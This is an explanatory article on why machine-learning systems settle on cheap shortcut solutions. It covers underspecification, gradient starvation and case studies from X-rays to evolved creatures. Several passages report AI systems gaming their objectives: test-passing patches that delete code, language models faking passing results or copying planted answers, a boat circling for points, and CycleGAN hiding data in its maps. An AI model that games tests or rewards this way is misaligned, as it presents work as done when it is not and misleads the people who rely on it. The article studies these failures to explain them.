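# Why learning systems settle on the cheapest solution that meets the objective

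## What is a cheap solution, and why does training leave a choice?

Machine learning adjusts a computer program until it scores well on examples of a task, instead of having people write out the steps by hand. For most tasks, many different programs would score well. Training tends to produce the one that is easiest for it to reach, which may not be the one the designers had in mind. Researchers have found this tendency in image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. They discuss it as shortcut learning, simplicity bias or reward hacking, terms whose meanings overlap but are not identical.

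### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy model may have two, while a large language model has many billions. The designers collect training data, such as correctly labelled photographs, and choose an objective, which is a single number that training pushes up or down. For labelled photographs, the objective is usually a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, so lower is better. For a program that acts, such as a game player, it is usually a reward, and higher is better. The optimiser is the procedure that searches for parameters with a good score. When the designers are satisfied, they deploy the model, which means using it on new inputs.

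Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and adjusts them over thousands or millions of steps. At each step, the optimiser computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters and has no information about what the designers meant. Other optimisers work by trial and error. Evolution copies and mutates the best-scoring candidates, and reinforcement learning makes actions that earned reward more probable.

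*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a case small enough to follow by hand. A model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, learns addition by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its training data contain one example, 1 + 1 = 2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The parameters start at (−1, 1). Because both inputs equal 1, the slope is the same for both parameters, and gradient descent raises them by equal amounts. After about ten steps, the parameters are near (0, 2) and the loss is almost zero. The model now gets 1 + 1 right, but it returns 10 for 3 + 5 because it computes twice the second number.

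The pair (1, 1), which does add, also has a loss of zero, as does every other pair that sums to 2, such as (5, −3).

### Many solutions, one score

This situation is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) applies the term to a whole training pipeline: the data, the model's design and the optimiser. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out examples, which designers keep out of training and use as a check. Although this check catches a model that has only memorised its training data, it doesn't catch Musat's doubling rule if every held-out sum is also 1 + 1.

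One of their examples comes from epidemiology and involves no neural network. A standard epidemic model has a parameter β for the number of people an infected person infects per day, and a parameter D for the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If the observed rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 fit the counts equally well. With the five-day illness, each case leads to 1.5 others, and the outbreak peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once. With the ten-day illness, each case leads to two others, and the peak is about 15%. A health ministry could not work out which outbreak to prepare for by collecting more early case counts, however accurate.

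Neural networks leave much more room for different solutions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On held-out ImageNet photographs, the copies were 75.9% accurate, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the spread was more than 20 times as large. The copies had learned different solutions, which the ordinary test could not reveal. The problem persists in medical imaging, where *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites seed-to-seed variation as a reason to require stronger evidence before declaring one model better than another.

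*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn yes-or-no rules on strings of seven bits, a setting where one can count the rules that fit the training data. There are 128 such strings, and training on 64 of them leaves the answers on the other 64 open, so 2⁶⁴ rules (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data without error. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would do no better than a coin toss on the unseen strings. Networks do far better when the true rule is simple. Both learners have the same data, so the advantage must come from a tendency of the network and its optimiser to settle on some of the fitting rules over others. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias. Nothing could learn from examples without some such bias, even though it can also produce bad results.

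### Cows and camels

The standard example of a bad result is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on cows at the beach.

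Suppose the training data is 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, while all the camels stand on sand. In 20 of the photographs, the animal is too distant or too badly lit to identify by shape. The intended solution classifies animals by shape, and if it gets all 20 of those photographs wrong, it scores 98%. A rule that labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel gets only the 25 cows on sand wrong and scores 97.5%, half a percentage point less. If both are then used where each animal is equally likely to stand on grass or sand, with the same share of poor photographs, the shape rule still scores 98% but the background rule drops to 50%.

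Kamath and colleagues (2021) write in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that background colour is "a very easy signal to use, and it barely hurts the loss". A model that relies on it therefore scores almost as well as one that doesn't, and a held-out set from the same collection would show the same small difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the information needed to choose between the two often exists, but people discard it. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue, but people usually shuffle all the photographs together before training.

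*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the pattern its current name. The paper sorts decision rules by how widely they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data, and others work there but fail on held-out data. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change, while the intended solution still works. In the paper's toy experiment, a network had to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape or a count of white pixels would also have separated them, but the network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

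Geirhos and colleagues explain this with the principle of least effort from linguistics, which George Kingsley Zipf made famous in a 1949 book. Speakers tend to use as little effort as communication allows, which is why "plane" is displacing "airplane". Geirhos and colleagues also caution that just as what is easy to say depends on the anatomy of the mouth and what the speaker has heard before, what is easy for a network to learn depends on its architecture, training data, objective and optimiser. For example, the star-and-moon shortcut was available to a network that connects every pixel to every unit, but not to a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image.

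A shortcut is an unintended solution that does well on the training objective and is easier for the optimiser to reach than the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as the reinforcement-learning form of shortcut learning, but the two differ in when the failure appears. In shortcut learning, the model gives right answers during training by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them, and it fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. Reward hacking is already a failure during training, because the system collects high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended.

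### When the shortcut scores the same, higher or lower

In the cow example, the shortcut scored slightly below the intended solution only because of how many cows happened to be on sand. With the same 20 poor photographs but fewer cows on sand, the shortcut could have scored higher.

| Cows on sand | Background rule, correct of 1,000 | Shape rule, correct of 1,000 | Score of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
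| 25 | 975 | 980 | lower |
| 20 | 980 | 980 | equal |
| 0 | 1,000 | 980 | higher |

When several rules score equally well on the training data, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built artificial data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, and their networks used only the simplest. In one test with 249 complex features and one simple one, scrambling all the complex features left performance perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because every feature would still have predicted the label perfectly. Distinguishing the rules would take examples for which the features predict different labels.

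If a shortcut scores higher than the intended solution, the objective is wrong. A perfect optimiser would end at the background rule, and improving the optimiser only makes that outcome more certain. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural, meaning that the best-scoring predictor has to use the misleading feature, and distinguish them from underspecification. The top row of the table also has this problem to a small degree, because the best possible scorer would judge by shape where it could and use the background for the 20 poor photographs.

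If the shortcut scores lower than the intended rule, the objective ranks the two correctly, but training stopped before reaching the better one. Longer training may reach it. But the remaining gain can be very small, five photographs in a thousand here, and gradient descent moves slowly where the slope is shallow. Regularisation, any addition to training that favours some solutions for reasons other than fit, can also keep a model from reaching the best score.

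The remedy therefore depends on how the shortcut scores against the intended solution. If they tie, the remedy is new data; if the shortcut scores higher, it is a new objective; and if the shortcut scores lower, it is more or different search. Seeing a deployed model mistake cows on beaches for camels is not enough to tell which of these is needed.

### Five kinds of cost

"Easy" still needs a definition that does not depend on which solution the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", but that statement cannot be false if the easiest solution is defined as whichever one the network learned. They add that researchers still need to work out what makes a solution easy. At least five different quantities can serve as proxies for how easy a solution is.

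A solution can be cheap in the sense that the optimiser needs few learning steps to reach it. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) formalises the cow problem with a background signal 100 times as strong as the animal signal. The slope of the loss for a parameter grows with the size of that parameter's input, so gradient descent picks up the background first.

Description length is the number of bits needed to single out a solution. For a network, it can be measured by the share of all possible parameter settings that produce the same behaviour. A function that fills half the space has a description length of one bit, and a function that fills a quarter has two. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that randomly drawn parameters would reproduce the trained behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language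 model, with a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or some 1.2 billion bits. They also found that networks which had overfitted their data occupied smaller regions, so by this measure they have longer descriptions. Whether training picks solutions in proportion to the space they fill is a separate question. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of that claim is probably false for real networks.

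Description length also gives a way to weigh a rule's complexity against its mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the bits needed to state the rule to the bits needed to describe the data once the rule is known. They predict that a learner will move from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when the complex feature saves more bits on the data than it adds to the rule. In the cow example, recording the background rule's mistakes takes about 27 more bits per thousand photographs than recording the shape rule's. If the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to state, its total becomes shorter only after roughly 370,000 photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule's total is shorter by almost 10,000 bits. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the order this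 calculation predicts.

Parameter norm is the overall size of the parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares. In Musat's addition model, the doubling rule (0, 2) has a norm of 2, and true addition (1, 1) has a norm of about 1.4.

When a system learns by trial and error, how often it tries each solution matters. If a coding model solves a problem properly in one of every 1,000 attempts and fakes a passing result in one of every 50, reinforcement learning initially has twenty times as many chances to reinforce faking.

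The last kind of cost is the work a trained model has to do for each answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gave language models math problems with the correct answer planted in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Copying that number takes much less reasoning than solving the problem.

These quantities can favour different solutions, so which solution is "cheapest" depends on the quantity measured and the optimiser used. Doubling the second number was the quickest rule for Musat's model to reach, but it has a larger norm than addition. Musat trained the model with weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises a large norm, and over several hundred further steps the parameters moved along the line of perfect fits from (0, 2) to about (1, 1). The model had learned to add from one example. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma,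 Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the same conflict between speed and norm in larger networks. Memorising the training data is fast, while the solution that works on new data is slower to learn but needs less parameter norm for equally confident answers. Ease of running and ease of discovery can also conflict. A loophole that takes one line to exploit needs little computation, but a system that never happens to try it can't learn to use it.

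Gradient descent follows the slope of the objective, not a separate goal of saving effort. Size and length affect it only if the designers penalise them. Experiments by Wang and colleagues illustrate this. In one setup the scoring program wrongly accepted any negative number as correct, and the trained models kept their reasoning intact but put a minus sign in front of the final answer. In the setup with the planted answers, the length of the written reasoning did not distinguish models that exploited the loophole from models that had none to exploit. The reward did not depend on length, so the models had no pressure to write less. The difference appeared only when Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway and forced an answer. The models that copied could already get the reward after a small fraction of the text.

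## Where has this behaviour been found?

The best-known shortcuts come from learners as different as image networks, evolving programs, a game-playing program trained on rewards, and animals. Most of the machine-learning cases date from before 2020. The researchers usually recorded enough to show how the shortcut scored against the intended solution, and sometimes enough to show what made it easier to find.

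### Hospitals in chest X-rays

The medical counterpart of the cow problem is a network that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The objective was a loss on labels drawn from radiologists' reports, and the intended solution was to find signs of disease in the lungs. In the training data, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers trained the networks on images from both and tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

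The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because it also ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH ones. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH 80% of the other images, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

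Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The two departments used different scanners, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

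To check that the networks were exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Using the hospital to predict pneumonia was therefore a shortcut that improved the score on the kind of data the network trained on.

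The networks probably also learned the cue in few training steps, because nearly every part of the image carried it, although Zech and colleagues did not measure how quickly this happened. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. In networks trained on artificially biased images, a shortcut made of noise across the whole image emerged in the early layers, which do the simplest processing, while a shortcut in one spot, such as a red square, emerged only in later layers.

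The pneumonia network had evidently learned something about the disease as well as about the hospitals, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they write that it predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". It still reached 0.815 in Indiana, where telling Mount Sinai from the NIH doesn't help rank patients. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals did no better there, at 0.725 and 0.756. All three figures are uncertain because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases.

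Newer medical models have the same weakness. Laboratories stain tissue samples differently, which leaves a recognisable pattern on microscope slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested how strongly ten foundation models pick up this pattern. These are large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, which can then be used to build diagnostic tools. A simple classifier using the numbers from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. In nine of the ten models, an image's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar numbers, shared its centre more often than its cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later test of 20 such models in which none was fully robust, although those with more training data tended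 to do better.

A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without relying on that information for a diagnosis. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) devised a test for this reliance. They train one version of a classifier with no images from a given hospital, and another with that hospital's images of every cancer type except one. They then test both versions on the missing type from that hospital. The second version was trained on more of the hospital's slides, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably learned to associate the hospital's signature with the cancers in its training images from there. On slides from a large public collection, they found substantial dependence on hospital signatures.

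Some medical shortcuts work in every hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* gives the chest drain as a typical cue for a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on it could score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Programs and bodies shaped by evolution

GenProg was a system that repaired faulty software by evolution. It made random edits to a program and bred from the versions that passed the most tests. The objective was the number of tests passed, and the intended solution was to fix the bug and leave everything else working. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

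In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran GenProg's patches and read them. Only 110 of the 414 patches produced the right outputs on GenProg's own tests. Many of the test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches, 104 amounted to deleting one piece of code or making the program leave a function early. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 105 bugs.

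The deletions worked because the failing test was often the only one that used a particular feature, so removing the feature removed the failure. In the image-processing library libtiff, GenProg removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

GenProg's shortcuts scored the same as a correct repair, which would also have passed all the tests. It found them because they were common among the edits it tried. Most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so a half-right repair scored no better than no repair, and the search was close to random. To test how far deletion alone would go, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's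 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two.

Correct repairs were also hard for GenProg to find, and some were impossible for it to make. When Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts and added tests to catch the bad patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests to catch those, it produced none. Another repair system could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could make only three of those patches.

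*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of similar surprises. In one, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. Language models that write code have since gamed tests in similar ways.

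Their collection also includes the best-known case of evolved bodies. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of simulated blocks and the small neural networks that moved their joints. The objective was average speed over the ground during a ten-second life, and Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Early on, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. The trick was easy to see in the simulation, and Sims removed it by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. His creatures later walked, swam and jumped.

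Random mutation is likely to produce falling before walking, because falling needs only a tall body, while walking needs limbs and a controller that work together. Falling may also have scored higher, depending on how tall the creatures could grow. A ten-metre pole that topples moves its centre about five metres, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A good walker would beat that speed, but a creature with badly coordinated legs would not.

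In a later experiment, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the objective to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as the jumpers without jumping themselves. They were long poles with a heavy head, and they toppled head first so that the foot swung up into the air.

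### When the objective favours the shortcut

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that became a standard example of reward hacking. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the agent to maximise its score in the video game CoastRunners, intending it to finish the race quickly. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct credit for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher than human players on average, so the problem was visible only from watching the boat and not from the score.

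Circling earned more points than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so ease of discovery cannot explain why training ended there. Circling may still have been easy to find, since an agent trying random moves is more likely to hit a few nearby targets than to finish a race.

DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to reward shaping, which means giving points for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Such points can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest potential-based scheme, every position has a value, and the agent gains or loses the difference in value when it moves. Under that scheme, the boat in CoastRunners would have gained nothing overall by returning to its starting point, but the game's targets gave it points again on every lap.

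Gradient descent found a higher-scoring shortcut of a different kind in CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. One part of the objective favours outputs that look like real maps and real photographs. The other part penalises any difference between a photograph x and G(F(x)), the photograph that G rebuilds from F's map, and does the same for maps. The visible content of the map, such as its streets and buildings, was meant to carry the information that G needed.

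The rebuilt photographs were more accurate than the maps seemed to allow. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues raised the contrast of the map, they found faint variations in regions that had looked blank. F, which made the map, was encoding the photograph in changes too small to see, and G, which rebuilt the photograph, was decoding them. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, or saving it as a compressed JPEG, was enough to disrupt the rebuilt photograph almost completely.

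The shortcut scored higher because the intended solution could not fully satisfy the objective. A map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. A network that drew ordinary maps would always lose points on those details. By encoding them invisibly in the map, a network could recover them and still produce a realistic map.

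The shortcut also took few learning steps. Chu and colleagues showed that gradient descent could adjust almost any map, by amounts too small to notice, so that G turned it into a photograph of their choice. Training F uses the same kind of gradient information, so it could find such adjustments too. Training also changed G, so the adjustment needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank over time, which made the shortcut easier.

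### A horse and some rats

Psychologists who study animals call the same pattern unintended cue learning. The most famous example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, rewarded correct answers with food and believed that Hans could calculate, read, use a calendar and analyse musical chords. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that showed otherwise.

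The first step was to ask Hans questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Hans was right 90% to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time otherwise, so the horse was getting the answer from the questioner. Von Osten thought Hans heard people silently speaking the question to themselves, but the horse did just as well when Pfungst did not even think the words.

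Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 6% of 35 when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading because Hans strained to look around them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see, and so concluded that the horse could answer without seeing the questioner.

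Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without intending to. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the horse and one the questioner, confirmed in most trials that the jerk came before Hans stopped, although the timings for von Osten were less clear. Pfungst could make Hans give any answer by deliberately moving his own head, and could make the horse fail by keeping still.

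As long as Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, he could score as well by following the questioner's head movements as by doing the sum. Following the head also took much less to describe than the intended solution, because the same rule worked for arithmetic, spelling and music. A horse may not have been able to learn the intended solution at all, in which case Hans could only follow the cue or guess.

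Geirhos and colleagues add a story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze whose walls differed subtly in colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for odour. Each colour had its own smell, so the two cues predicted the route equally well, but smell was much easier for a rat to use. The evidence is weaker than for Hans, since the story comes from a conversation with one researcher in the early 1990s and an email from 2019 confirming it.

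Based on such cases, Geirhos and colleagues argue that one should not credit a machine with a higher ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its result. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903. The rule is a useful caution, but it provides no estimate of how likely a shortcut is in a new system.

### How often does it happen?

A striking case can show that a shortcut is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the system took the shortcut because it was cheap, since almost any outcome looks cheap afterwards by one of the five kinds of cost. Qi and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they built Kali, which only deletes code, and showed that it did as well as GenProg's wider search. For the X-ray networks and Sims's creatures, the explanations of why the shortcuts were cheap are plausible reconstructions.

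Anecdotes are even less informative about frequency. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. They did not ask about experiments in which evolution did what the designer wanted, so the total number of experiments is unknown. Ninety stories would be 9% of 1,000 experiments but less than 0.1% of 100,000. Lehman and colleagues also write that a mismatch between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people, but that could be true even if surprises are rare.

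The count could also be too low. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results are never published, because researchers treat them as bugs, fix them and move on. Other shortcuts go unnoticed because they keep working. For example, a hospital that tested a pneumonia network only on its own patients might never learn what the network relied on.

Studies that examine a whole set of results, including the successes that anecdotes usually leave out, can give a rate, but only for that set. GenProg's patches passed the tests for 18 bugs, but for 16 of those bugs, none of the patches was correct. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's performance at its training hospitals and its performance elsewhere. The network did significantly worse elsewhere in three of them, and they found no significant difference in the other two.

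## Why do networks learn the easy feature first and then neglect the harder one?

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how strongly it affects the loss. A network therefore learns fastest about features (properties of the input) that change its output a lot for a small change in the parameters. Once the network has used such a feature to remove most of the error, the slope of the loss is too shallow for it to learn much about anything else. A model with two parameters can show both effects.

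### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model has to predict a label of +1 or −1 from two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first is always 4 times the label and the second always equals the label, so either one predicts it perfectly. The first could stand for a background that fills most of a photograph, and the second for the animal in front of it. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the parameters w₁ and w₂ both start at zero, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label.

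For an example labelled +1, the output is 4w₁ + w₂ and the loss is ½(4w₁ + w₂ − 1)². An example labelled −1 gives the same loss, because every sign flips. The slope is four times as steep for w₁ as for w₂, so each step moves w₁ four times as far. The model then multiplies w₁ by 4 to get the output, so the large feature's contribution grows 4² = 16 times as fast as the small feature's. Training ends when the two contributions add up to 1, with 16/17 from the large feature and 1/17 from the small one. With a step size of 0.01, training goes as follows.

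| Steps | Large feature's contribution | Small feature's contribution | Remaining error | Small feature's contribution if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.036 | 0.394 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.050 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| 25 | 0.932 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.634 |

On the first step, the model learns as much about the small feature as it would if that were the only feature. After that, the shrinking error slows learning. By step 25 the error is below 1%, and the small feature's contribution stays near 0.06, although on its own it would have kept rising towards 1. If the two features later disagree, as when a cow stands on sand, the output is 16/17 − 1/17 = 15/17 in favour of the background.

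This solution also has the smallest parameter norm of all those that fit the data, about 0.24. Relying only on the small feature would take a norm of 1. The solution reached fastest is also the one with the smallest norm here because the parameters started at zero. In Musat's addition model, the parameters started at (−1, 1), and the solution reached fastest did not have the smallest norm.

A feature can also be large because it is repeated. Sixteen copies of a feature of scale 1 would together contribute 16/17, the same as one feature of scale 4. A cue that covers many pixels, such as the hospital signature in the chest X-rays, therefore has the same advantage as a cue with large values.

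The same arithmetic can favour the intended solution. If the animal had a scale of 4 and the background a scale of 1, the model would rely almost entirely on the animal, even though the background predicted the label perfectly. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, Murali, Puli and colleagues likewise found, using medical and other images, that a misleading feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier for the network to learn than the intended one. They also found that such features show up early in training, in the network's first layers.

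### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, instead of the squared error. For two classes it is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the output multiplied by the label. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in that answer. The slope of the loss has size 1/(1 + e^m), and this error signal multiplies the update of every parameter.

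The error signal is 0.5 at a margin of 0. Once the easy feature has produced a margin of 4, the signal is 1/(1 + 54.6), or about 0.018. The network then learns any other feature about 28 times more slowly than it would have at the start.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so learning never stops completely. But in the two-feature model, raising the margin from 4 to 8 takes about 50 times as long as raising it from 0 to 4. When the margin reaches 4, the small feature contributes only 0.24 of that 4. If the small feature had been trained alone for the same number of steps, it would have produced a margin of about 1.17.

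*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks trained on the logistic loss with weight decay, when two features differ in strength and overlap in the same examples. The worked example also shows starvation under the squared error. As the large feature's scale goes from 1 to 2 to 4, the small feature's final share falls from 1/2 to 1/5 to 1/17.

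They also showed this effect with points on a plane. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes, and both coordinates carried information about the class. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both coordinates to draw a curved boundary. In the other, the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and other architectures did not make it use the vertical coordinate. Since only that small shift differed between the arrangements, this is good evidence that an easy solution can suppress a feature the network would otherwise have used.

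Pezeshki and colleagues repeat a thought experiment in which a network is trained on a chess book that marks each best move with a red arrow. The network can reach zero loss by following the arrows, which leaves no error from which to learn chess. The researchers accept that it learns to follow the arrows, but object that it does not also learn chess. This neglect does no harm if every future book also has arrows, and ignoring weaker features can even protect a network from overfitting.

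### Learning speeds in larger networks

The neural tangent kernel extends this argument to large networks. For every pair of examples, the kernel gives how much a gradient step on one would change the output on the other. In a very wide network these amounts barely change during training, so the labels can be split into patterns that the network learns independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the fraction of a pattern still unlearned after time t is e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size.

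If the two features from the worked example varied independently and the model had to learn a separate response to each, their eigenvalues would be in the ratio 16 to 1. When the error on the large feature had fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error on the small one would still be at 75%.

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give the same exponential curve for linear networks with one layer. With two layers the curve is S-shaped, so a network seems to learn nothing about a feature for a while and then learns it quickly. They also found that before networks learn any feature, they learn the best single answer to give without using the input. If 80% of the training photographs show dogs, the network's answers to every photograph first drift towards "dog". One reason is that networks add constants called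 bias terms to their calculations, and these act like an input present in every example. Convolutional networks and people who practised a categorisation task over three days both behaved this way.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse linear networks trained on clustered examples in which a shortcut dominates. They find that a direction has a larger eigenvalue when it separates more of the examples. Suppose the background separates 95% of the examples, while the other 5% differ only in shape. If the two cues are equally strong and the examples scatter around their cluster centres with a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 for the background and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 for the shape, so the network learns the background seven times as fast as the shape.

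The imbalance remains however long the network trains. In the same example, the finished network gives the background a weight of about 0.90 (0.95/1.05) and the shape a weight of 0.33 (0.05/0.15). Without any scatter, both weights would be 1. Putting weight on a cue adds its scatter to the output as noise, so a large weight lowers the overall error only if the cue helps with enough examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues call gradient starvation a leading cause of lopsided learning under the logistic loss. Lim and colleagues' result qualifies its role because they obtained it with the squared error. They also show that a loss designed to counter starvation by penalising large outputs brings a linear network closer, as the penalty grows, to the squared-error solution, which still relies on the shortcut.

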